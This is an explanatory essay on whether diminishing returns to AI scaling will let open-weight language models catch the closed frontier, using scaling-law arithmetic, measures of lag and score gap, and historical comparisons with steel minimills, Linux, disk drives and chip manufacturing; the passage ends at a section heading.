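# Will AI scaling level off and let open models catch the frontier?

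## What does the convergence forecast claim?

The convergence forecast is that the best AI models will soon stop improving much, that models anyone can download will catch up, and that AI models will then become a commodity, sold on price. It concerns large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, and is based on how developers build them.

A language model writes text or code by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the model affect one another. Training sets these weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors in predicting a vast body of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the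 training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Developers usually measure pretraining progress by loss, the average error in next-token prediction. Loss falls along a regular curve that flattens as developers use more compute, meaning more calculations. A formula fitted to that curve is called a scaling law. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a scaling law in which ten times more compute removes about 30% of the loss that training can remove. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute but removes about 30% of what is left, which is a smaller reduction.

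A closed model, such as the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, stays on its developer's servers, where customers pay to use it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, publish such models. Open-weight models are not fully open source unless they also come with the account of their training data that the standard definition requires. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) did.

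The frontier is the best performance that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The dispute is about how long spending that much will keep a developer ahead.

### A chain of five claims

The idea is a few years old. Tunguz (2024), in *What Happens When AI Performance Asymptotes?*, looked at scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, saw models of different sizes and makers bunching together, and concluded that the value of the model business should collapse once a free model was as good as a paid one. Some bunching was bound to happen on an exam that stops at 100%, but the worry has lasted. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from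 the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe the same fear in August 2026, now with much stronger open-weight models behind it. Spelled out, the forecast has five steps:

1. Returns to pretraining diminish.
2. No other scaling axis takes over. A scaling axis is any quantity that a developer can increase to improve a model: pretraining compute is one, RL compute another, and inference compute, which the model uses while it answers, a third.
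3. The frontier therefore slows.
4. Followers keep improving, because good methods spread and hardware gets cheaper.
5. Buyers stop seeing a difference between rival models, and the price falls towards the cost of supply. Economists call this commoditization, and steel bars and server operating systems are the usual examples.

Diminishing returns to pretraining have the firmest mathematical support, but they don't show on their own that the frontier will slow. Progress can stay steady if developers increase the input fast enough or find a different one, and they have done both. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, mostly because of higher spending. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains have come increasingly from later training stages and from extra compute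 at the time of use. A slowing frontier is therefore an inference that depends both on diminishing returns to pretraining and on developers finding no new input to scale. The frontier could also slow if money, electricity or data ran short.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest assumption is that no new way of scaling models will appear. They treat training as an ever closer imitation of a fixed body of human text, so a model that already imitates the text well has little left to gain, whatever its budget. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training material generated by models) change what the model trains on, and the researchers are unsure whether their result still holds in that case.

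Good evidence shows that followers keep improving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. For language models, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. The drop can be larger in individual cases. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained its open-weight Kimi K2.5 on less than a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, and the two models score almost the same.

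But cheaper training does not close the gap by itself, because it also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lowers the budget needed to reach a given performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises what any given budget can achieve, including the leaders' larger budgets. By the time followers reach the leaders' earlier performance, the leaders have moved ahead. The gap closes only if performance has a ceiling, or if returns diminish so fast that the leaders' extra money hardly matters. The fourth step can therefore be true even if the third is false, but it closes the gap only if the third is true.

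Followers' progress can also stall even if scaling at the frontier levels off. Methods spread more slowly when they are kept secret, and Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Open models can catch up only if their developers keep releasing weights. Alibaba has released the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it offered the large Qwen3-Max only as a service.

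Commoditization is the step in the forecast least tied to the others. It can fail even if every earlier step comes true, since a leader may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave. It can also happen before the earlier steps do. Lorica (2026), who admits to a bias towards open source, argues in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* that an open model need only be good enough for the job, and that a lead of a few months matters less when a cheaper model can already do the work. If Lorica is right, much of the market could become a commodity business while the frontier is still advancing rapidly.

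### Three things people call convergence

Arguments about whether open models are catching up often run together three quantities that can move in different directions.

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at the start of December 2026.

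Another measure is the score gap, the difference between the best closed and the best open-weight score on a single date. In the strict sense, convergence means that this gap shrinks towards zero. It is often measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI estimates by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. By Mozilla's reading of the index, the gap was five points on 1 September 2026.

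The remaining sense of convergence is commercial, meaning that buyers no longer pay more for closed models because of the difference in capability. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of this. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, may beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around the model, but largely to the difference between benchmarks and real tasks.

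### How gap, lag and speed fit together

The lag and the score gap are linked by simple arithmetic. Write F(t) for the frontier's score at time t, and suppose the best open-weight model matches the frontier of some months ago. Its score is then F(t − lag), and the score gap is F(t) − F(t − lag), which is the distance the frontier has covered in the meantime. So:

score gap ≈ lag × speed of the frontier

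The relation is exact if "speed" means the frontier's average speed during the lag. If it means a longer-run trend, the relation is approximate, because the frontier jumps when companies release models.

Epoch AI found an average score gap of 8 ECI points and an average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. That is 2 points a month, which can be used to work out the effect of a change in either the gap or the lag.

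| Case | Frontier speed (ECI points a month) | Lag (months) | Score gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Frontier at half speed, same lag | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Frontier at double speed, same lag | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Frontier at double speed, half the lag | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In the bottom row, open developers take half as long to catch up as before, but the gap in scores is unchanged. There is therefore rapid convergence if we measure the lag, but none if we measure the scores.

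The implied speed of 2 points a month is high. When Epoch AI fitted a line directly to the frontier, it got 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. The difference comes largely from the rule for catching up. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the closed model is not significantly better, and counting these near-ties shortens the lag. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months and the implied speed drops to 1.3 points a month, close to the fitted line. Halving and doubling work the same way under either rule.

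The fixed lag is also an assumption, and it affects whether the gap closes completely. Suppose followers are four months, or 8 points, behind when the frontier slows from 2 points a month to 1. If they improve mainly by copying, they can't outpace the leaders for long, so the lag stays at four months and the gap shrinks to 4 points but doesn't close. If they improve independently, using published research and cheaper chips, they might continue at 2 points a month and close the 8-point gap in eight months. Full convergence therefore requires either followers that can improve without copying or a frontier that stops completely, in which case even followers that only copy would catch up once the lag had passed.

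For measures of ability that grow exponentially, the same reasoning gives a ratio. One example is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and that open models trail by 4.4 months. On those figures, the leading closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the lag held steady, so would the ratio, but the difference in hours would keep growing. Whether the gap closes can therefore depend on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point as a theorem.

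### The case for a moving target

Opponents of the forecast can accept that every scaling curve flattens. They argue that developers keep finding new curves, and that each one starts a new round of improvement. Dario Amodei gives the full argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his reasoning can be judged separately.

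In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. Each extra dollar buys much less improvement as spending rises. But a tenfold increase in spending may raise a model's skill from that of an undergraduate to that of someone with a doctorate, and customers will pay for that. Companies still have this incentive when training becomes more efficient. If a new method halves the cost of training, a company can train the 40% model for $5 million or the 60% model for $50 million, and Amodei expects companies to put the whole saving into the better model.

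Developers also change what they scale. Until 2023 they mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 they added RL for step-by-step reasoning. Early in a new kind of scaling, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brings huge gains, so several companies can afford to compete near the top. Amodei calls this a "crossover point", and DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, appeared at one. On this reading, a near-tie is a sign that a new kind of scaling has just begun, and the field should spread out again as spending on the RL stage rises to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

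Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. If followers stayed a constant four months behind, this speedup alone would widen the score gap from 2 points to almost 5.

Cloutier and colleagues also describe a frontier that keeps moving, but they find followers farthest behind at the start of a new era, whereas Amodei expects them to be nearest at the start of a new curve. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which models use tools over many steps. In each era a closed developer leaps ahead, then the others work out the method and narrow the gap. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Cloutier's team at SemiAnalysis measures how long open models take to match the first closed model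 of an era, and by then the leaders have usually released something better. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that passed the six-month-old GPT-5.2 on the team's tests. But a week earlier Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which was about ten ECI points above GLM-5.2. Five weeks after Fable's release, Kimi K3 reduced the gap to about five points.

The frontier stays ahead of open models only while new scaling axes keep appearing and followers need time or money to exploit them. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the time open models need to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era. If this lag halved each time a new axis doubled the frontier's rate of improvement, the score gap would stay constant, and predictions that it will narrow or widen would both be wrong.

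## Which earlier technologies became commodities, and does the comparison hold?

People who expect AI models to become commodities argue mostly from history, pointing to industries in which a cheap or free product caught up with an expensive one. They don't all rely on the same part of that history, so an objection to one comparison may not apply to the others.

### Who made the comparison

The best-known version is a memo that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer whom Fortune (2023) named as the author, circulated inside Google in early April 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, an investor's word for a lasting advantage over competitors. The memo leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it.

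Sernau was reacting to the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released for research use in February 2023. Within about a week of the release, the weights were circulating publicly. Over the next month or so, hobbyists and university groups got LLaMA running on laptops and even on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and trained chat versions of it for $100 to $300. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that stores the changes to a model's weights in a compressed form, up to several thousand times smaller. These changes can be stacked, so one group's work on dialogue can build on another's work on following instructions without repeating the original training. Sernau concluded that small models, improved every few days, would outpace giant ones that take months to retrain, and that people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.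 He also saw little use in secrecy, since Google's researchers kept leaving for other companies.

The evidence in Sernau's memo was weaker than its tone suggested. One example was Koala, a $100 chat model from Berkeley. People who compared its answers with ChatGPT's preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, but this tested pleasant conversation more than difficult work. GPT-4 judged another model, Vicuna, and Sernau himself called that method suspect. Most of the models also started from LLaMA, whose expensive training Meta had already paid for.

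Tunguz's March 2024 argument was different because it depended on a ceiling in model performance. He expected profits to move from models to applications and developer tools, and cited cloud computing as a precedent because its infrastructure had become a commodity, with three vendors holding 65% of the market. But cloud computing is an odd precedent for a collapse in value. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Amazon has cut its cloud prices 134 times since 2006, yet its cloud operating margin reached a record 39.5% in early 2025.

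Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, compared AI to Linux, the free operating system that now runs much of the internet. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he recalled that large technology companies invested heavily in their own closed versions of Unix, an older operating system, before Linux overtook them. He expected AI to develop in a similar way. *The Rise of Open Weights*, a history by the software consultancy Scott Logic, notes that Meta never planned to make its money from selling models, since its income comes from advertising. In Dubach's view, Meta gave Llama away to keep any single company from controlling a layer that its own apps might depend on.

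Dubach's own comparisons, from March 2026, are with steel reinforcing bar and airlines. Airlines illustrate how a business with high fixed costs and low costs per additional sale is tempted to cut prices until they barely cover the additional sale. Dubach reports that the world's airlines earned a net margin of 0.8% between 1945 and 2000. He borrows the point from the investor David Cahn, who was writing about the rental of AI chips and limited it to markets without a monopoly or oligopoly. That condition may not be met if only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading model.

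### How cheap steel caught up

The steel comparison comes with a theory of why good companies lose, which Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen developed in the 1990s and called disruptive innovation. People now use "disruption" for almost any upheaval in business, but *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes a specific sequence.

The process begins with overshoot, in which established companies improve their product faster than customers' needs grow, because their best customers pay well for improvements. Eventually the product does more than buyers at the bottom of the market can use. Those buyers may then consider a worse product that is cheaper or more convenient, and a newcomer can survive by selling to them.

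The established companies then sensibly retreat. Their managers fund projects with high margins and large, known markets, and the bottom of the market offers neither. The newcomer wants to move up because each step brings better margins, and as its product improves, more of the established companies' customers find it adequate. According to an article in Harvard Business Review, disruption has occurred once mainstream customers adopt the newcomer's product in volume.

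According to Shortform's *Technology Disruptors*, a summary of Christensen's main book, buyers first choose the product that does the job best, then the most reliable, then the most convenient, and finally the cheapest. They move to the next criterion when most products satisfy them on the current one. A product is a commodity when it reaches the last stage, where buyers choose on price.

Steel shows the whole sequence. A traditional integrated mill smelts iron ore in a blast furnace and then turns the iron into steel. A minimill instead melts scrap in an electric furnace. According to Dubach, the first mill built by Nucor, the most aggressive minimill company, cost $6 million, when a comparable integrated plant cost $500 million or more. But scrap varies from batch to batch, so early minimill steel was poor, and the mills could sell it only as reinforcing bar, which builders bury in concrete.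 The big producers gave up that low-margin business without much regret.

The newcomers could move upmarket because their process could improve. Christensen explained in Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* that disruption requires a "technological core", something inside the product that its makers can extend to harder jobs. Minimills learned to control the amounts of metals such as nickel and zinc in the melt, and eventually made steel good enough for cars. Hotels have no such core, so Holiday Inn, which entered at the bottom of the market in the 1950s, stayed there. Moving up would have meant copying the luxury hotels' way of doing business.

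Plant records from 1963 to 2002, analysed in Collard-Wexler and De Loecker's *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), show that minimills spread more slowly and unevenly than Dubach suggests in describing them as taking one segment after another until none was left. Minimills produced 24% of American hot-rolled bar in 1977, 40% in 1982 and 81% in 2002. In sheet steel, which sells to more demanding buyers, they still had only about 15% in 1997, some three decades after they entered the market. A new technique, thin-slab casting, let them into sheet. Nucor's first sheet mill, at Crawfordsville in Indiana, succeeded so quickly that the company built a second in Arkansas, according to ASM International, a society of materials engineers. By 2017, more than 100 minimills made nearly two-thirds of the country's steel, according to Shortform's *History of Steel Innovation Shows Market Disruption*.

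The real price of steel fell by half between 1982 and 2000. Early in that decline, the price of bars and ingots, where minimills were gaining market share, fell about ten percent more than the price of sheet. Some mills using the older, integrated technology survived. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker found that by 2002 these were on average as productive as minimills, mainly because the worst integrated mills had closed and the better ones had taken over their output.

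The same records show that steel products hardly changed in forty years, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. Hot-rolled bar made up 23% of the industry's shipments in 1963 and 22% in 2002, and the steel of 2000 was very similar to the steel of the 1960s. Minimills needed decades to catch up even though the products they had to match stayed nearly the same.

### How reliable is the theory?

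Christensen and colleagues report that forecasts made with the theory in 2004 were right for four of six industries. Sood and Tellis (2011) found less support for it in a broader test, *Demystifying Disruption*, which examined 36 technologies in seven markets. Technologies that initially performed worse than the established one rarely disrupted companies. They were also no cheaper than the older technologies, and established companies introduced them as often as newcomers did. Steel is therefore a good example of a pattern that may be uncommon, and people who choose it as a precedent already know the outcome.

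Christensen also argued that in the early years of an industry, the best product is usually a closed one, because its maker can fit all the parts together closely. Once products are good enough, standards emerge, buyers mix parts from different suppliers, and the early leader's advantage fades. This reasoning led to his most famous mistake. He expected Apple's iPod to fail, and in June 2007 he predicted that the iPhone would fail too, according to Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong*. He later told Harvard Magazine "I was wrong, and then I was right", because phones running Google's open Android system had by then taken about 80% of the market.

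Android runs on about 80% of smartphones, but Dubach estimates that Apple earns 80% to 85% of the industry's operating profit on the remaining fifth. An open product can therefore win most of the users while a closed one keeps most of the profit, and forecasts of commoditization are about profit. Dubach accepts this for phones but doubts that it applies to AI, because a model that returns text is far easier to replace than a phone with all its apps and accessories.

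### Linux, disk drives and chips

Open-model supporters like the comparison with Linux best because anyone can copy the software. *How open is open enough* (West, 2003) describes an early computer industry in which each manufacturer controlled both the hardware and the software of its machines. Unix and Windows could run on hardware from different makers, which made the machines more alike and gave power to the companies that supplied the operating system. Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, then let users and even competitors shape its development.

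West and Dedrick (2001), in *Open Source Standardization*, explain this as a trade-off between control and adoption. Microsoft kept control of the operating system and Intel of the processor, and both encouraged competition in the other layers. Linux's developers gave up control even of their own layer, the operating system.

Cheap hardware helped Linux displace Unix. Unix sellers had designed their own computers, and sometimes their own processors. *History of Unix Part 4* describes how inexpensive PCs built from standard parts undercut those machines after 2000. Linux ran well on these PCs, and even demanding customers adopted it. Fortune (2013) reports that most telephone switching equipment switched to Linux in the mid-2000s, and that every major stock exchange did so between 2007 and 2010.

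But Linux took a long time to beat Unix in server sales, and Windows did so first. eWeek's *Windows Finally Beats Unix, But Linux Is Coming on Strong* reported in the mid-2000s that spending on Windows servers had passed spending on Unix servers, when Linux servers brought in $1.6 billion a quarter. At the end of 2011, according to Linux Today's *Linux servers keep growing, Windows & Unix keep shrinking*, Linux machines accounted for 18.4% of server revenue and Windows machines for 45.8%. These figures measure revenue, so they understate the use of Linux, which people can install for free. Even so, a paid, closed product held almost half the market by value twenty years after Linux first appeared. Unix also declined slowly. Linux Today's *The last days of Unix* quotes a forecast that Unix server revenue would fall from $10.2 billion in 2012 to $8.7 billion in 2017.

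Switching costs explain some of that persistence, but perhaps less than it seems. Hong and Rezende (2006), in *Network Effects, Switching Costs, and Underlying Preferences in Operating Systems for Servers*, found that these costs mattered in the choice between Linux and Windows but are easy to overestimate. A company may keep its old system because switching is too costly or simply because it prefers that system.

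The comparison with AI is weakest on how the free product is made. Linux grows through small contributions of labour that stay in the code for everyone to build on. An open-weight model needs an expensive training run before anyone can contribute, and Scott Logic points out that without the training data, outsiders cannot easily study or change the model they have downloaded. Sernau's answer was LoRA, which does let improvements accumulate. But those improvements depend on a base model, and somebody has to pay to train the next base model.

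Christensen first worked out the theory in the disk drive industry, where drives repeatedly overshot what customers needed. Between 1975 and 1990 the standard drive shrank from 14 inches to 8, then to 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. Each smaller drive at first held too little data for the main customers and was used instead in a new, smaller kind of computer. According to Shortform's summary, by the time the 3.5-inch drive could hold enough for a desktop machine, the 5.25-inch drive offered almost three times the capacity, but customers no longer chose it for the extra space.

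Overshoot therefore made smaller drives more valuable instead of leading straight to a price war, and in this case newcomers benefited. Christensen and colleagues found that established drive makers usually led innovations that improved capacity, which their customers were asking for, while newcomers led those that made drives smaller and more rugged. So an industry can keep improving along a new dimension while its leaders lose their position.

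Advanced chip manufacturing, by contrast, became concentrated in fewer companies. At the start of the 2000s, about two dozen companies could make logic chips, which do calculations, with the most advanced process of the day. By the early 2020s, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could. GlobalFoundries, a large manufacturer, stopped developing its next-generation process in 2018 because it could no longer justify the investment. Each generation needed more expensive factories and equipment, including lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

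The physics of chips was widely taught and the machines were for sale, but a rival also needed years of experience in running the process and enough customers to pay for a plant costing many billions of dollars. Customers could not easily switch manufacturers, because engineers design an advanced chip for one manufacturer's process and must redo much of that work to use another's. Designers of phones and AI processors also kept wanting more transistors than the previous generation could provide. Older kinds of chip, which go into cars and household appliances, have many more suppliers, so a near-monopoly in an industry's newest products can exist alongside a crowded market in its older ones.

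### When one method levels off and another begins

Chips also show that a plateau in one measure can hide continued progress. The clock speed of desktop processors, the number of cycles they complete each second, rose steeply during the 1990s and levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Processors kept improving because manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip and later changed the shape of the transistor so that it could keep shrinking.

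Christensen and colleagues credit Foster (1986) with observing that a technology usually improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. A graph of its performance against time or effort forms an S-curve. When a new method replaces an old one, the industry moves from one curve to the next, and its overall progress depends on how well the two overlap.

As a made-up example of the effect, suppose one method can add up to 50 points of performance and improves fastest in year 3, and a second method can add up to another 50. Each follows an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the points gained by year t are 50 / (1 + e^(m − t)) and m is the year of fastest improvement. The table compares the results if the second method improves fastest in year 8 with the results if it does so in year 12.

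| Year | First method alone | Both, second method peaks in year 8 | Both, second method peaks in year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 47.6 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| 8 | 49.7 | 74.7 | 50.6 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 94.0 | 55.9 |
| 12 | 50.0 | 99.1 | 75.0 |

If the second method arrives early, total performance climbs steadily even though the first method has almost stopped improving by year 6. If it arrives late, performance stays flat for several years, and an observer in year 8 could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the technology is mature.

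If a follower always stays two years behind, the gap is the difference between one row and the next. With the late second method, the gap narrows to 2.8 points in year 8 and then widens to 19.1 in year 12, even though the follower does nothing differently. We would therefore expect cheap rivals to catch up both when a technology stops improving and during a pause between two methods.

None of this guarantees that a second method will appear. S-curves are hard to use until a technology's history is over. Joshua Gans and co-authors argue that a technology has no single S-curve, because its path depends on how much its developers explore new approaches and how much they exploit the one they have. A company that already profits from one approach has less reason to replace it, so a curve may flatten partly because companies stopped looking for alternatives. An older method can also regain the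 lead. Sood and Tellis found that rival technologies often overtook one another more than once.

### The same four questions for every case

The cases are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: Did the product become better than buyers needed? Did the know-how spread? Could buyers switch cheaply? Did the leaders find a new way to improve?

| Case | Did performance exceed need? | Did know-how spread? | Was switching cheap? | Did leaders find a new dimension of improvement? |
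|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, they retreated into sheet steel |
| Unix against Linux | For many server buyers | Yes, anyone could read and change the Linux code | Partly, since companies had to move their software | Not enough to save Unix |
| Disk drives | Yes, repeatedly | Yes | Fairly cheap between drives of the same size | Newcomers usually led the move to smaller drives |
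| Leading-edge chips | Not for the most demanding buyers | Only to a few companies | No | Yes, repeatedly |
| AI models | For some tasks; unsettled for difficult work | Largely, after a delay; unsettled whether this will continue | Cheap for single requests; unsettled for larger systems | Yes so far; unsettled whether more will follow |

Need is the hardest of the four to judge for AI. A builder has no use for a reinforcing bar ten times as strong as the plans require. It is less clear how much ability would be too much in a model, because a better model can take on work that nobody would have given to its predecessor. People who use a model to summarize an email may already have reached overshoot. The SemiAnalysis team had not, since it still preferred a closed model for its own daily work.

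AI know-how seems to spread more like steelmaking know-how than like the know-how for advanced chips. Scott Logic describes how quickly other developers adopted reasoning after OpenAI introduced it, and DeepSeek published a technical report along with the weights of R1. Minimills melt steel that other producers have already made, and the university team behind Vicuna did something similar when it trained the model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. But money and computing power don't spread this way, and chipmakers dropped out largely because of the cost of the next factory.

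Dubach's strongest argument is that customers can easily switch models. Most suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer can change models by editing two lines of code, and the free program LiteLLM gives access to more than 100 suppliers through one interface. He allows one exception, which he considers minor, for models that a supplier has customized for a particular client. His argument covers programs that send and receive text. It is less convincing for a company that has built its working routines around one supplier's agents, where switching might be more like leaving Unix than buying steel from another mill.

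The leading AI developers have found new ways to improve their models more than once, most clearly with reasoning. Steel bar, by contrast, stayed the same while rivals caught up with the leading producers. Disk drives may be the closer precedent, because know-how spread, customers could switch fairly easily and the industry kept finding new ways to improve its product. Newcomers gained most from those changes, since they offered smaller drives that established customers did not yet want.

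Open-weight models have a similar opportunity. Sernau praised them for being faster, more private and easier to customize. Dubach describes an Alibaba model from February 2026 that runs on one second-hand graphics card costing about $2,000 and, by Alibaba's own tests, matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks. If buyers come to care most about running a model on their own machines, the developers of open models will have the lead. Reasoning, by contrast, first came from a closed developer and improved what its best customers were already paying for, the kind of change that established disk-drive makers usually survived.

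## Why would diminishing returns let small budgets catch up?

The histories of steel and server software suggest that cheap rivals catch up when a product stops improving, but they don't show how long this would take in AI. In July 2025, Gundlach and colleagues calculated this for two hypothetical developers, one that spends $1,000 on training every year and one whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows exponentially. In their calculation, the bigger spender's lead grows for about three years, then shrinks towards zero, even though it outspends its rival by an ever larger factor.

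### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss falls as a power law in compute. This means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With their exponent of 0.050, that factor is 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss. The curve must eventually flatten, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because the formula would otherwise bring the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text.

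*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, builds in a floor and separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss that comes from having too small a model, and the term with D is the loss that comes from having too little text. E is the floor, which no amount of training can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade size against data. If it chooses the best mix, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put the Chinchilla values (α = 0.339 and β = 0.285) into this expression and got an exponent of 0.155.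 Gundlach and colleagues therefore use:

L(C) = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is the floor, and the rest is the removable loss. The 1070 only sets the scale, which depends on the units and on how the developer splits text into tokens. The exponent matters most. Ten times more compute multiplies the removable loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70, the 30% reduction described earlier.

For example, training with 10^20 operations leaves a removable loss of 0.85 nats and a total loss of 2.55 nats. Nats use natural logarithms, so the model is in effect choosing among e^2.55, or about 12.8, equally likely tokens. At the floor of 1.70 nats, the number would be about 5.5.

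### Two developers, three growth rates

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations at 10^17 operations per dollar. Three things then change each year:

- Hardware performs 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, in line with the doubling every two years known as Moore's law.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, which amounts to a doubling about every eight months.
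- The frontier developer spends 3.57 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues get this figure by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs by the 1.4 that comes from hardware.

Both developers benefit from the hardware and the algorithms. The small developer's effective compute, meaning raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year without any extra spending. The frontier developer's grows 14 times a year. After t years the gap between their losses is:

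gap(t) = 1070 × (3.92^t × 10^20)^−0.155 − 1070 × (14^t × 10^20)^−0.155

The floor is the same for both developers, so it cancels out and the difference simplifies to about 0.85 × (0.81^t − 0.66^t). Each year, the small developer removes 19% of its remaining removable loss and the frontier developer removes 34%. The table lists the difference, along with how many years ago the frontier developer was at the small developer's current level.

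| Year | Frontier developer's budget | Small developer's removable loss | Frontier developer's removable loss | Gap in loss | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $12,800 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.4 |
| 10 | $338 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.01 | 9.6 |

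The gap rises at first because both developers have plenty of loss left to remove and the frontier developer removes it faster. In the first year, its loss falls by 0.29, against 0.16 for the small developer. By the sixth year, the frontier developer has so little removable loss left that cutting it by 34% lowers its loss by only 0.04, while the small developer's 19% cut lowers its loss by 0.06, so the gap is shrinking. Even an infinite budget could only bring the frontier developer's loss down to the floor, so its lead can never exceed the small developer's removable loss, which shrinks every year.

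The gap peaks when both losses are falling at the same speed. Writing h for yearly growth in hardware efficiency, a for algorithms, s for frontier spending and α for the exponent 0.155, the peak comes after

t = ln[ ln(h × a × s) / ln(h × a) ] / (α × ln s)

years, which is 3.3 with the numbers above. (The paper calls this an inflection point, but it is a maximum.) At the peak the small developer's model is choosing between about 22% more equally likely tokens than the frontier model.

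The starting budget affects how large the frontier's advantage is at its peak, but it does not appear in the formula for when the peak comes. The formula counts years from when that budget was enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put that year at 2017 for a budget of $1,000. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the frontier's advantage over a developer whose budget stayed at that level should have peaked in the early to mid 2020s.

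The calculation predicts that scores will converge while the small developer's lag, shown in the last column of the table, grows. The small developer is 4.8 years behind in year 10 and almost ten years behind in year 20, yet by then the difference in loss has nearly disappeared. This is compatible with Pilz and colleagues' point that large investors reach each new capability first.

The assumptions can't all hold for twenty years, since the budget column reaches $114 trillion, about what the whole world economy produces in a year. But the gap doesn't depend much on the budget growing that long. If the frontier developer stopped raising its budget after year 5, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues ran similar variations and also found little change, because by then the frontier developer is on the flat part of the curve.

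### How much depends on the exponent

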